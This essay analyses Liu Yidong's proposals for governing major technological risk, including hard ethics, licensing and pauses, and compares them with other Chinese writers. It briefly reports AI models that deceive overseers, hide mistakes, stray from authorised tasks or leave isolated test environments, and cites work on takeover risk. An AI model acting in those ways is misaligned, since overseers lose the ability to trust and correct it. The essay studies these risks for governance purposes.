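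The history of language models fits this well, though the example is not Liu's. In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the design behind today's models, and tested it mainly on translation. A committee looking for dangerous AI research in 2016 would have had no reason to forbid work on better translation. By the time ChatGPT appeared in 2022, engineers around the world knew how to build a transformer.

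Liu also extends the timing problem to the safeguards themselves. People have to notice a gap, understand it, argue about it and agree before they can repair it. Meanwhile its causes become entrenched, until starting again may be easier than repairing. One proposed way around the timing problem is for social scientists to work with designers from the start and shape the technology as it develops, without waiting for a forecast of the harm. Liu prefers this to similar methods, but he doubts that there are enough trained people or money to do it everywhere in time.

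Liu leaves out the period between too early and too late, when the danger is visible but few people can yet cause it. Leading AI models may be in that period now, because few companies can train them. Anthropic tries to use this period by setting capability thresholds that serve as early warnings. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. If they had, the company did not acknowledge the warning, which is close to what Liu predicts. But METR thought the risk was still low, so the warning may have come early enough to be useful.

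### Four dilemmas and a race between developers

Liu considers society's inability to correct its errors the most serious gap of all. He explains it with four dilemmas:

- **Prisoner's dilemma.** Each of two parties does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, so both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Liu takes it to show that people don't reliably learn from their mistakes.
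- **Moving-train dilemma.** People discover an error while the activity that produces it is under way. They can't pause to fix it, so they carry on, argue and make corrections all at once.
- **Double-edged-sword dilemma.** This is Liu's first premise, that benefits cannot offset ruin.
- **Magic-ring dilemma.** Ever weaker actors, robots included, can do enormous wrong.

His reading of the prisoner's dilemma is odd, because the prisoners may understand their situation perfectly and still betray each other. Applied to AI companies, this is more worrying than his reading, since better information alone won't help them cooperate.

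A small error, Liu says, needs only a correct understanding. A large one usually needs four conditions:

1. People understand the error and agree about it.
2. They expect everyone to gain from correcting it.
3. They can take effective joint action.
4. Other relevant conditions hold at the same time.

The last condition is so vague that it could explain any failure, so his argument depends on the first three. Liu thinks environmental policy has met the first condition but not the second, and cites the American refusal to sign the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases. (The United States did sign it, but never ratified it.) His conditions are demanding, but governments have met them at least once, with the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which he doesn't discuss. Under it, they phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer while factories were still making them. Manufacturers had substitutes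 to sell, so they could expect to gain.

In 2020 he thought that technological risk had not met even the first. In *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, Dong (2025) describes conference after conference at which experts identified shared risks from AI, but calls their consensus only apparent.

Suppose one of two leading AI companies finds that its new model hides mistakes from its overseers, and that a repair would take six months. The rival hasn't seen the tests and may blame the first company's training methods, so there is no agreement yet. Meanwhile, the first company's engineers may be using an earlier version with the same flaw to write code for the next one, so they depend on the system they are trying to correct.

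If the first company pauses alone, it loses customers to the rival, and if the rival's model has the same flaw, the world is hardly any safer. Both might gain from a joint pause, but each would need to know that the other had stopped, and a data centre looks much the same from outside whether or not it is training a model. Partly for this reason, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants outside evaluators inside every leading company. In a passage that SE Gyges quotes, he calls this the key step in verifying any commitments about pace.

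OpenAI did stop once without such an arrangement. Reuters reported in September 2026 that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

So a developer can sometimes stop even while its rivals carry on. OpenAI also had selfish reasons to stop, since customers don't want a model that deceives them. But it held back only one model and kept developing others, releasing GPT-6.2 Astra in November. In Liu's terms, OpenAI corrected a small error on a moving train. If he is right, the large error is the train's speed, which no company can fix alone.

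Recombinant DNA research is a better precedent for pausing a technology to correct it. In 1974 leading biologists called for a halt to certain experiments, and researchers held off until they had agreed on safety rules at a conference at Asilomar in California the following year. Liu mentions Asilomar only to cite another scholar's finding that society had become little better at adapting to biotechnology by 2015. Yet the biologists paused first and corrected afterwards, which people often cannot do according to the moving-train dilemma, and they did it with one of Liu's four examples of destructive knowledge. Their field was small, though, with no customers waiting, and they resumed their work once they had agreed on the rules.

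## His response to ChatGPT and his proposals

Liu seems to have published little about AI since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. His 2024 article in Philosophical Analysis is the one clear example, and any later writing on DeepSeek, AI agents or newer models is hard to find. His detailed proposals for controlling dangerous research date from 2020 or earlier, before most people had used a language model.

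### The AI outbreak

The 2024 abstract opens with an "AI outbreak" (AI大爆发) and the weak response to it. Liu blames thin academic research, the fragility of human society and flaws in the Western model of technological development. He thinks the gaps in humanity's safeguards are now more obvious than ever, and that the resulting crises have already brought humanity into a "high-risk society". The English abstract is more diplomatic, using "mainstream" where the Chinese has "Western".

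Nearly all of this was in the 2020 article. Liu used the same word for outbreak there, but he applied it to advanced technology in general, listing AI alongside synthetic biology and gene editing. His leading example later changed to AI, but his diagnosis stayed about the same. So did his urgency, which could hardly increase because he had already put major technological risk at an unprecedented maximum on six counts, including probability.

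Liu didn't have to revise his diagnosis after ChatGPT, which is mildly to his credit. But the diagnosis fits gene editing and chatbots equally well, so it doesn't explain much about chatbots, and nothing in the abstract depends on how language models work.

He had some reason to call the response weak. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No leading developer announced such a pause. According to *放心与放大* (roughly "Reassure and Amplify"), a Fudan University report for the 2026 World AI Conference, three years of calls for tighter regulation had no clear effect, and competition between models became fiercer.

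Liu Yidong's 2024 remedy combines bottom-line thinking with the "reconsideration of science and technology" (科技审度), an idea of Liu Dachun, a philosopher at Renmin University of China. Liu Yidong had cited the idea in 2020 as a third attitude towards science, besides defending and criticising it. In *科技审度与新科技文化* ("Reconsideration and New Culture of Science and Technology"), Liu Dachun (2024) explains it as sizing up the situation, drawing the appropriate conclusions and making the necessary choices. Liu Dachun is mostly concerned with culture. He thinks science came to dominate it and drifted away from the arts and humanities, and he wants to reunite them.

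Liu Yidong proposes bottom-line thinking as a way to reach a decision when experts keep arguing. Reconsideration is his approach to governing well over the longer term, through openness, compromise between extremes and decisions by consensus.

These two methods conflict, since one is for acting without consensus and the other seeks it. They could be used in sequence, with a pause to allow time for careful weighing. But some choices have no middle option, such as whether to publish a recipe for a pathogen, and anyone who benefits from delay can always ask for more weighing.

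In the Chinese abstract, but not the English one, Liu calls for faster construction of a "world science centre". He presumably means a centre in China, and he may believe it would practise a safer kind of science. The proposal creates another tension, because he blames competition for much of the danger and other countries would see the centre as one more competitor.

### Caution and its costs

Liu applies bottom-line thinking (底线思维), a stock phrase in Chinese politics, to technology. He argues that whether to develop a technology should depend on whether people can control its harms, however large its benefits. While experts still disagree, he would slow or pause high-risk research. He says humanity has a long future, so a few decades sooner or later hardly matter to it, although individuals and companies can't risk missing their chance.

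He defends this by comparing the consequences of each side being wrong. If the pessimists are wrong, technology at worst arrives late, but if the optimists are wrong, disasters follow and people may lose their last chance to correct the error.

Delay can cost a great deal, though. A few decades may be nothing to humanity, but they are everything to a sixty-year-old with a disease that faster research would have cured. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a ten-year pause in AI research would cost 50 million lives because treatments came later, and that ruin would kill all 8 billion people now alive. Counting only those people, the pause would save more lives than it cost if it lowered the chance of ruin by more than

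50 million ÷ 8 billion ≈ 0.6 percentage points

That is a small reduction, and counting future generations would make the required reduction even smaller. So even enormous losses from delay don't refute Liu, but he does have to show that the risk is large enough for a pause to reduce it by that much.

A bigger difficulty is that a pause might raise the risk. If careful developers stop, careless ones may build the most capable systems first. A 0.6-point increase in the chance of ruin would then be as bad as an equal decrease would have been good. People can infer from the asymmetry that the stakes are high, but not whether stopping alone makes things better or worse.

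Liu's best answer is his idea of the "competition trap" (竞争方式陷阱), in which the way people compete does more damage than losing would. His example is nuclear war. If nobody can control the system at the end of the AI race, it makes no difference who builds it. This is a strong argument for a joint pause, but it is less useful to a government deciding whether to stop alone, because that government also has to believe its rival will slow down in response.

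Liu is somewhat hopeful about leaders' motives. He argues that decision-makers can leave slow harms to their successors but face the consequences of fast ones themselves. The rich also cannot buy their way out of major technological risk as they can with pollution. An AI executive therefore has a reason to want safety. But the company gets most of the profit from its own speed and bears only a small share of the danger, so an executive who sincerely fears the outcome can still hurry.

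Seth Baum, whose work Liu dismissed in 2020, has since proposed nearly the opposite rule for language models. In *Assessing the risk of takeover catastrophe from large language models* (2025), Baum sees some risk of takeover by future models, because experts disagree about the limits of deep learning and current models have surprised people. He wants governance to include monitoring and a readiness to take more aggressive measures if warning signs appear, but says such measures may be unwarranted until then.

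Baum's rule avoids acting on every false alarm, but it works only if people recognise the signs in time. OpenAI's models have since left an isolated test environment, and METR found it plausible that Anthropic's had crossed an early warning threshold. Neither incident is close to a takeover, but someone following Baum's rule should at least count them as signs. Unless governments agree beforehand which signs matter and what they will do, they can argue about each one until it is too late, which is the indecision Liu wants to end.

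He therefore asks for methods of making decisions before consensus and within fixed time limits, and faults John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* for paying too little attention to deadlines. He says people should create such methods quickly, but not who decides when time runs out or what happens if nobody does. That default affects who gains from stalling, since a delay helps opponents of the research if it must stop at the deadline and developers if it may continue.

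Liu's deadlines could also slip. Fudan University describes how the European Union's AI Act ran into trouble because its technical standards weren't ready. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed tying the start of the duties for high-risk systems to the availability of those standards.

### Hard ethics

Liu's main proposal is "hard ethics" (硬伦理), compulsory rules that would apply to researchers everywhere. The rules would forbid some research outright. In other high-risk fields, including synthetic biology, gene editing and strong AI, each researcher would need a licence from a national or international authority.

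The licence would come with duties, which Liu takes from a 2007 declaration by the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Researchers must examine all possible consequences of their work and change or even stop it if they find a danger. If they can't decide alone, they must suspend the work and warn the public. Anyone who broke the rules would lose the licence and could never again work in that field or publish results.

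A worldwide tracing system would then check what researchers publish. Every text, photograph or video reporting results from a high-risk field would carry a code showing that its author had a licence. If the code was missing or false, the system would delete the item, with AI doing some or all of the work. The United Nations and other international bodies would establish uniform laws and ethical rules to support these measures. Liu also wants a cap on the total amount of major technological risk, but he gives no unit for measuring it, and risk has no standard unit like the tonne used to cap carbon emissions.

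Licensing is the most practical part of Liu's proposals. Doctors and reactor operators already need licences, and American laboratories must register before keeping certain dangerous pathogens. For AI, though, Liu would license the wrong thing, because inspectors can find the large companies and huge data centres behind leading models far more easily than they can find every programmer. It is also unclear who would need the licence if an AI system did the research.

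Narrow lifetime bans have been tried. After the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies in 2018, a court sentenced him to three years in prison and health authorities barred him for life from work in assisted reproduction. He left prison in 2022 and set up a new laboratory to study gene therapy, whereas hard ethics would have kept him out of gene editing altogether.

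Such a severe penalty would deter people with careers to lose, but it would also give them a reason to hide mistakes. In American aviation, a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid punishment, because regulators want to learn about it. Under hard ethics, a biologist who had accidentally made a virus more contagious would have a duty to warn the public, and might end her career by doing so. Liu could fix this by protecting people who report themselves, but he doesn't propose it.

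The tracing system could seriously damage open research. Outsiders often find flaws in AI models, and under a broad reading of Liu's rules they would need licences to publish their findings. An authority could silence a critic by revoking their licence. Deletion is also hard to reconcile with Liu's premise that knowledge can't be unmade. Once a dangerous result has been online for an hour, somebody may have copied it, so most of the protection would have to come from controlling the research before publication.

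AI policing could also delete many papers by mistake, because the system has to recognise which papers belong to a high-risk field before it can demand a code. Suppose it scans a million papers without codes each year, and 100 of them are dangerous work by unlicensed authors. If it catches 99% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it would delete 99 papers correctly and 9,999 by mistake. Human reviewers could correct most of these errors, and Liu allows for AI that only assists. But the one dangerous paper that got through would probably be by someone clever enough to disguise it, as his own principle about ability implies.

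Liu says the UN should help to establish the law, but he doesn't say who would enforce it, for example by inspecting a military laboratory that refused entry. The talks on autonomous weapons show how easily a few powerful states can stop a binding rule. If national authorities issued the licences, each government would be judging its own laboratories. An authority strong enough to overrule them all would hold the kind of power that Liu warns about in his magic-ring dilemma, and he gives no reason to think that its officials would resist temptation better than anyone else. Its files would also be a guide to the world's most dangerous research, so one theft could undo years of secrecy.

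His proposal to reward safety work needs no such authority. Liu complains that science gives prizes for discoveries even if their applications prove disastrous, and pays too little to people who protect humanity. He wants a "distribution revolution" that would make safety a lucrative career and so create a talented interest group with a reason to defend it. It would be hard to know whom to pay, because when a disaster doesn't happen, nobody can identify who prevented it. But funders could pay for results they can check, such as a working vaccine or a flaw found in an AI model before its release. This is the easiest of his proposals to adopt, because a country could begin alone without falling behind in much.

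### Liu among Chinese writers

Liu Yidong's term has caught on mainly among colleagues. Wang Yanyu lists "destructive knowledge" among the keywords of his 2020 article and wants AI risk to become its own research field. Liu Xiaoting calls Liu Yidong's proposed shift from putting production first to putting safety first timely and constructive. But he thinks nuclear weapons have made another world war much less likely, whereas Liu Yidong attributes the absence of one to luck. He also calls it suicidal to govern old technology by developing new technology, an objection that would apply to using AI to police science.

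Others reached similar positions without citing Liu. After China's leadership issued guidelines on the ethics of science and technology in March 2022, academic societies organised a series of meetings, including one in September on major technological risk. Wang Tianmin and Gao Jianzhu (2022), in *科技异化新态势下伦理治理的新精神* ("The New Spirit of Ethical Governance"), mention forbidden research areas as an idea already under discussion and want strong limits on high-risk research. The order of these events is not evidence that Liu influenced the guidelines.

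The closest comparison on AI is Weng Chunlu's *从二阶防控到四阶规避* ("From Second-Order Prevention to Fourth-Order Avoidance", 2025). Weng, a doctoral researcher at the Central Party School, also starts from bottom-line thinking but doesn't cite Liu. He wants to prevent an AI "Chernobyl", and says designers should treat the worst case as certain, not improbable. He proposes that important systems have a physical cut-off, like a circuit breaker, that works independently of their software. Models that can write code by themselves would face monthly audits, and developers would be liable for life for extreme failures. If any region detected an extreme risk, it could freeze particular functions in similar systems worldwide until experts had assessed them.

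Weng's controls suit AI better than Liu's in one respect, because operators can switch off a running system, unlike knowledge. But his global freeze would be easy to abuse. A government could disable a rival's systems by announcing a danger, and a false alarm could shut down software that hospitals depend on. Treating every worst case as certain also gives regulators no way to decide which to prevent first.

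Two other proposals are milder. Zhang Hui and Li Qiufu (2024), in *新兴科技的预防式伦理治理路径探析* ("Precautionary Ethical Governance of Emerging Technologies"), combine the precautionary principle with responsible innovation, which Liu Yidong considers inadequate. Liu Yongmou and Li Weibo (2024), in *有限技术治理的理论建构与时代意蕴* ("Limited Technical Governance"), prefer modest tools and gradual steps, and want institutions that govern the governors. Gradual steps offer little protection if the first large error is fatal, but hard ethics badly needs such institutions.

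Wang Dazhou (2024), in *从中国式现代化看科技重大风险全球治理* ("Global Governance of Major Technological Risks"), shares Liu's view that rivalry between great powers prevents control of such risks. Wang proposes that China lead through a culture of harmony once it is strong enough to overcome adversaries without fighting. Liu ended his 2020 article by calling China's peaceful rise a source of hope. But Wang's proposal gives China good reason to keep racing until it is that strong, and its rivals can reasonably doubt that it will stop.

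Chinese AI policy puts much more weight on growth than Liu does. In *人工智能安全治理研究报告* ("Research Report on AI Safety Governance", 2026), the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government-affiliated institute, describes the national drive that the State Council launched in August 2025 to spread AI throughout society. The institute calls for a "safety core" inside a "development flywheel", whereas Liu wants proof that AI can be controlled before development goes ahead.
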